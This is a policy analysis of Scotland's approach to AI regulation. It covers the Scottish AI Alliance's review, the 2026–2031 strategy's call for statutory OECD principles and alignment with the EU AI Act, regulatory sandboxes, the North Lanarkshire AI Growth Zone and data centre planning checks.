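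Seven volunteers from the Alliance's Leadership Group carried out the review, including its chair, Catriona Campbell. They reused evidence from the development of the 2021 strategy and added material from web searches, published research and conferences. They sorted the evidence into seven themes: people and society, the public sector, business, research, leadership, skills, and technology infrastructure. From this they drew up observations and then recommendations.

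The review was less independent than its name implies. The Alliance was assessing a strategy that it was also delivering, and Scottish Government officials supported the work. One of them, John Fotheringham, had helped develop the strategy. He led the review project and helped write the report, according to his article for the Scottish AI Alliance.

The reviewers wrote that existing links with the UK Government "need to be deepened and strengthened". They listed contacts with several UK bodies, including Donelan's department, but did not discuss the exclusion from Bletchley. They mentioned the AI Safety Institute in passing and gave no opinion of it.

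None of the 21 recommendations under the seven themes calls for new regulation by the Scottish or UK Parliament. Most concern public engagement, investment, skills and Scotland's reputation in AI. One is for an "AI Trust Index" to track public attitudes. The reviewers summarised the debate on regulation, including the UK white paper and the EU's planned AI Act, but noted that nearly all the relevant powers were reserved.

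The review overlooked some of what Scotland could do. The Scottish AI Alliance recorded an earlier proposal to make public bodies buy only AI that fitted the vision of Scotland's AI strategy. The strategy's developers had dropped the idea because they were unsure what procurement rules would apply after the UK left the EU. By 2024 that uncertainty had largely passed, and procurement was one of the stronger tools available to Scottish ministers, but the reviewers did not revive the proposal.

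The Scottish AI Alliance asked for views on the draft recommendations between 26 January and 29 February 2024. It received 52 responses, most of them broadly supportive, according to its *Independent Review of AI in Scotland* (2024). It then sent the report to the Scottish Government and expected a formal reply that spring.

Ministers responded briefly to the review. In a foreword to the Alliance's third State of AI report, Lochhead (2024) wrote that the government supported the recommendations and would concentrate on business, training and infrastructure. He promised that a full response "will follow", but none seems to have appeared. He also announced the mandatory AI Register in the foreword. This went further than the review, which had mentioned use of the Register only as an example of good practice for public bodies to share.

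## What does Scotland now want from UK regulation, and what has it promised to do itself?

The Scottish Government wants the UK Parliament to put the OECD AI Principles into law, and wants UK rules to make it easier for Scottish firms to sell AI in the European Union. It has promised to review whether devolved areas need more safeguards, but it has not promised to legislate. The UK Government has no general AI bill, and its business secretary has argued against one.

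### Reactions to the AI Opportunities Action Plan

The UK Government published its AI Opportunities Action Plan, written by the technology entrepreneur Matt Clifford, on 13 January 2025. Ministers agreed to act on its 50 recommendations, many of them on computing power, data and skills. Labour had come to power in July 2024 promising binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models, but the plan put economic growth first.

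The Scottish Government complained that the plan overlooked Scottish expertise. As with the Bletchley summit, it objected more to Scotland's exclusion than to the policy. Scottish ministers also wanted growth from AI, and they soon saw a use for the plan's AI Growth Zones, which are areas chosen for large data centres. In June 2025 Lochhead (2025) told the Scottish Parliament's economy committee that ministers had already engaged with the UK Government on the zones.

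The Scottish AI Alliance's *Our Response to the UK's AI Opportunities Action Plan* was more welcoming. It contains personal views that the Alliance requested from members of its Governance Group, not an endorsement by the Alliance itself. Catriona Campbell, the chair, called the plan's announcement "a pivotal moment" and hoped that wider access to computing power would help Scottish public bodies and small firms compete. She also wanted Scotland to keep its AI talent.

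### UK legislation in December 2026

The UK still has no general AI law. The King's Speech of May 2026, which set out the government's planned bills, contained no dedicated AI bill, as the law firm Lewis Silkin noted in its commentary *King's Speech 2026* (2026).

The UK Parliament has passed narrower powers. The Crime and Policing Act 2026, which became law in April, lets UK ministers change online safety law to deal with illegal AI-generated content and the use of chatbots to commit certain serious offences. Ministers must report on progress by 31 December 2026, according to Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook*, another law firm's briefing. Internet services are reserved to the UK Parliament, so these rules will mostly be set in London.

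In the autumn, UK ministers turned to the dangers of more powerful AI. In October they announced a package of security measures, including what Muncaster's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (2026) called "tweaks to legislation". That month, Breese's *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (2026) reported that the government was struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should cover. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of MPs that humans must always keep control of AI systems, and urged other countries to unite behind that principle (the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026)).

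Days later the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC that an AI law was "not something any one country could pass". He warned that a UK law could cut Britain off from the newest models (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*).

His objection is serious for rules on frontier developers, who could delay a release in Britain. It applies much less to the Scottish request, because a law requiring UK regulators to apply five broad principles would not make an American company do anything before releasing a model. UK ministers had also considered a similar duty in 2023.

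### What the 2026 strategy says about regulation

The Scottish Government arranged its 2026–2031 strategy as an "AI Stack" of eight layers, such as skills, data centres and semiconductors. The last layer, regulation, surrounds the others because it affects them all. The chapter on regulation begins with the public's need for certainty about privacy, personal data and intellectual property, and businesses' need for clear rules.

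Scottish ministers commit to pressing for a UK approach that puts the OECD principles "on a statutory footing". UK regulators currently apply similar principles, from the 2023 white paper, as guidance. If the principles were in an Act, people could ask a court to review a regulator that ignored them, and a later government would need Parliament's agreement to drop them. An Act that required regulators to consider the principles would be fairly weak, while one that required companies to follow them would be much stronger. Ministers do not specify in the chapter which they want.

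The chapter is also inconsistent about how much ministers would accept. Earlier in it, they write that a reference to the principles in UK "legislation, regulations or guidance" would provide more certainty, but guidance would fall well short of the statutory footing in the formal commitment.

Second, ministers want UK regulation to leave room for alignment with the EU AI Act "so far as is practicable". This means they are not asking the UK to copy the Act.

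Ministers have promised to review whether to regulate in devolved areas for additional safeguards in particular sectors, and to use the review to show closer alignment with the EU Act. They have also promised a report on "the scope and requirement for AI regulation in Scotland". The commitments overlap so much that one document might meet both. Both are due "by 2027" and belong to the strategy's first phase, which Lochhead (2026) dated to 2026–27 in a letter to the economy committee, so ministers may be aiming for spring 2027. There was no sign of either document by early December 2026.

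Ministers have promised only to study regulation, so they could keep their promises by concluding that Scotland needs no new rules. But they have plenty to consider in the review. The EU Act classes some uses of AI as high-risk, including systems that mark students' work, decide who gets public benefits or sort emergency patients by urgency. The Scottish Parliament could apply requirements similar to the Act's to schools and hospitals that use such systems.

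SPARRAv4 is a Scottish tool that uses more than 4.8 million health records to predict who is at risk of an emergency hospital admission in the next year. A Scottish law could require the health service to test tools like this for bias, record how staff use them and tell patients about them. A 2021 Act of the Scottish Parliament also lets Scottish ministers make regulations to bring devolved law into line with new EU law. That power would be of limited use here, because much of the EU's AI Act is about product safety, which is reserved to Westminster.

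### Would EU alignment help Scottish firms?

The Scottish Government has a long-standing policy of staying close to EU law, and in the strategy it also makes a commercial case for alignment. Ministers argue that a firm from a country with voluntary AI rules bears the heavier burden when it sells into a country with legal ones, because it has "to prove rather than state compliance" on whatever terms the foreign authority sets. UK rules closer to the EU's would therefore help Scottish firms reach European customers and investors.

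This applies to a fairly small group. The strategy estimates that Scotland has 296 AI-focused companies, but that figure includes research institutions and innovation centres. The EU Act covers a firm outside the EU if it supplies an AI system there, or if people in the EU use the system's output. Most businesses that only use AI domestically have no duties under it. EGG Lighting, a Scottish manufacturer that uses AI to draft marketing copy and replace paper forms, would probably have few duties even if it sold its lights in France.

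Gigged.AI, a Glasgow company, is a more relevant case. Its software matches contractors to companies' projects and gives each match a score. The EU Act treats AI for recruiting and evaluating workers as high-risk, so a firm selling such a system in the EU would generally have to:

- manage its risks and check the quality of its training data;
- keep technical records and logs;
- design it so that a person can oversee it; and
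- assess it against the Act's requirements before putting it on the market.

Not all of this applies yet. The Act's bans on certain practices, such as most uses of AI to infer employees' emotions at work, have applied since February 2025. Its duties on developers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. The high-risk duties were due in August 2026, but the EU moved to postpone them to December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

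The argument about the burden of proof is weaker than it looks, because a French competitor of Gigged.AI would have to prove compliance too. A Scottish firm does have to appoint a representative in the EU for a high-risk system, and it does not get the priority access to EU testing schemes that small firms based in the EU get. But both disadvantages come from being outside the EU, so a UK statute would not remove them.

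The OECD principles would not help much with the paperwork either. A firm that can show it follows a general principle of transparency still has to produce the detailed technical file that the EU requires. UK law would save exporters money if it required much the same tests and documents as the EU does, so they could do the work once. They would save more if the EU accepted assessments carried out in Britain, but that would take an international agreement, which the chapter does not propose.

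The argument is stronger as a warning against a UK law that conflicts with the EU's. A Scottish exporter now has one detailed set of AI rules to follow, the EU's, and an incompatible law from the UK Parliament would add a second.

Ministers' example of how the EU goes further is also a poor one for Scotland. They cite Article 51, which covers general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". These are the very largest models, and no Scottish company is known to make one. The rules on high-risk uses matter far more to Scottish firms.

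There is a reasonable case for a lighter UK regime. Firms that sell only in Britain or the United States would have to pay to meet EU-style duties without gaining access to a new market. In a March 2025 survey, 61.9% of the small and medium-sized Scottish firms that responded were not using AI, and new paperwork might deter some of them from starting. The UK would also be following rules that it has no vote on and that the EU itself has struggled to introduce on time. Exporters can comply with the EU Act without any change in UK law.

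But this argument is only about the costs to business. A person in Dundee whose job application is rejected by software has the same interest in having a human check the decision as a person in Dublin. That interest is a better reason for legal safeguards than export costs, and it is closer to the purpose of the OECD principles.

### Scotland's position in 2020

The Scottish Government already supported European rules in 2020, when it responded to EU proposals by agreeing that there was a "pressing need for a common European AI regulatory framework". In its response, *European Commission white paper on artificial intelligence*, it argued that different national rules would harm people and businesses inside and outside the EU.

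In 2020, the Scottish Government advised the EU to examine existing laws first, then adapt them, and pass new ones only where gaps remained. It wanted sector-specific rules to come first, with general legislation covering only what they left out, such as some fundamental rights. The EU instead passed the AI Act, a single law covering many sectors. The Scottish Government wants to align with that Act, but its plan for a sector-by-sector review is closer to its 2020 advice.

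### Sandboxes and the AI Growth Lab

A regulatory sandbox lets a firm test a product on a limited scale under a regulator's supervision, sometimes with rules relaxed. The Financial Conduct Authority runs one for financial services. In October 2025 the UK Government proposed an AI Growth Lab, which would extend sandboxes across the economy. For example, if a rule assumed that a person would fill in a form, the lab might suspend the rule for a few firms using AI, watch the results, and then recommend keeping it or changing it for everyone.

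The Regulating for Growth Bill, announced in the May 2026 King's Speech, would give UK ministers powers to let companies test AI tools with fewer safeguards under controlled conditions, according to *UK legislative plan keeps AI focus on growth* (Figueiredo, 2026). Industry groups welcomed the idea but still wanted clarity on wider AI regulation. Others worried about the loss of safeguards and about ministers changing rules with less scrutiny by Parliament.

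The Scottish Government said it would work with the Growth Lab and similar schemes, "innovating where appropriate". Its emphasis is different: it presents sandboxes as a way to protect users in sectors where Scotland has more freedom to regulate, as well as to help businesses. It has not named a sector or regulator, but legal services could be one possibility, since Scotland regulates its own legal profession. A Scottish sandbox could not relax data protection or product safety law, and a UK sandbox that relaxed devolved rules would normally need legislative consent.

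### Cooperation on investment in Lanarkshire

The two governments work together more easily on data centres. Scotland's first AI Growth Zone is in North Lanarkshire, east of Glasgow, where the main partners are the data centre company DataVita and the American computing firm CoreWeave. The strategy puts private investment at more than £8 billion and forecasts over 3,400 jobs, including 800 "high-value" roles in AI and digital infrastructure. It does not describe the other jobs, many of which may be in construction. The zone is also meant to provide a community fund for 15 years.

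The zone needs decisions from both governments because electricity connections are reserved and planning is devolved. In the strategy, Scottish ministers promise to work with the UK Government on the zone and to explore an "AI Accelerator" linked to it. The two governments' disagreement over AI law has not prevented this, probably because the zone brings in money and does not require either to change its view of regulation.

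Scotland's most concrete new rules for the AI industry are also in planning. On 16 September 2026, the day of a vote called by the Scottish Greens on halting new AI data centres, the Scottish Government announced an extra environmental check for data centre applications (Holyrood's *Scottish Government adds environmental check to new data centre applications* (2026)). Developers must now provide an environmental impact assessment for any data centre above 50 megawatts, including those already awaiting a decision.

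Ministers also promised national planning guidance by the end of the year. Scott Arthur, a Labour MP, wrote that opposition parties had "forced" them to (Arthur (2026), in *Progress on Data Centres in Scotland, but more work remains*). His claim is partly fair. The March strategy already included a promise of guidance on what makes a data centre "green", but not of a national framework for approving or rejecting applications.

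### The economy committee and outside critics

The Scottish Parliament's Economy and Fair Work Committee held three evidence sessions on AI in November 2025. Most of its ten witnesses came from business, and its findings are mainly about adoption, skills and funding. In its convener's letter, *Artificial Intelligence and the Scottish economy* (Johnson, 2026), the committee concluded that "the biggest risk is inaction".

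The committee wanted an ethical framework and said organisations "should be required to demonstrate" how they had put it into practice. In his reply of 23 March, Lochhead promised an ethical framework for public bodies by the end of 2026 and pointed to the mandatory AI Register. He offered both to private firms only as examples of best practice, so the government did not accept the committee's idea of a requirement for everyone.

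Witnesses also called for measures to protect artists, including searchable registers of AI training data, a right for creators to check whether their work had been used, and compensation for past use from a fund paid for by AI companies. The committee recognised that many of these measures were outside the Scottish Government's influence. Lochhead replied that ministers would work with the UK Government, but he did not back any particular measure.

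GovInsider's commentary *Governing AI in the legislative gap* describes a "governance gap", in which Scotland is responsible for health and education but cannot regulate the technology used in them. This is fair for product rules, but part of the gap exists because Scotland has not used some of its devolved powers.

Another weakness is the strategy's lack of attention to extreme risks. FutureScot reported that before the strategy came out, Patrick Harvie, a Green member of the Scottish Parliament, asked Lochhead about potentially "catastrophic risks", and Lochhead agreed to take such concerns "on board". The strategy lists seven risks, including privacy, jobs, gender inequality and pressure on energy supplies. It omits loss of human control, AI help with making weapons, and cyber-attacks by AI, although attackers could use AI against Scottish hospitals and councils.

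### Ministers since the May 2026 election

Alyn Smith's responsibilities now include AI policy and strategy (the Scottish Government's *Minister for Innovation, Technology and Tertiary Education*). He supports the education secretary, whereas Lochhead had handled AI as business minister. Smith studied European law and spent 15 years in the European Parliament, so he knows the institutions with which the strategy seeks alignment. In October he told a political magazine that some, but not all, of the hype about AI was overblown (Holyrood's *Alyn Smith* (2026)). He does not appear to have said publicly whether he will press the UK Government for statutory principles.

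Hannah Mary Goodlad, the public finance minister, is responsible for the data centre guidance. She told a conference in Edinburgh on 24 November that people were "rightfully concerned" about AI, and mentioned a recent protest of 6,000 people in the city. She said the government would "do AI" but "in a very Scottish way", with benefits for the communities that host data centres (O'Sullivan (2026), in *We need to take the public with us on AI*). She also spoke of the need to listen to people's fears and counter misinformation, but did not mention the promised review of safeguards or any request to the UK Government in the reported remarks.
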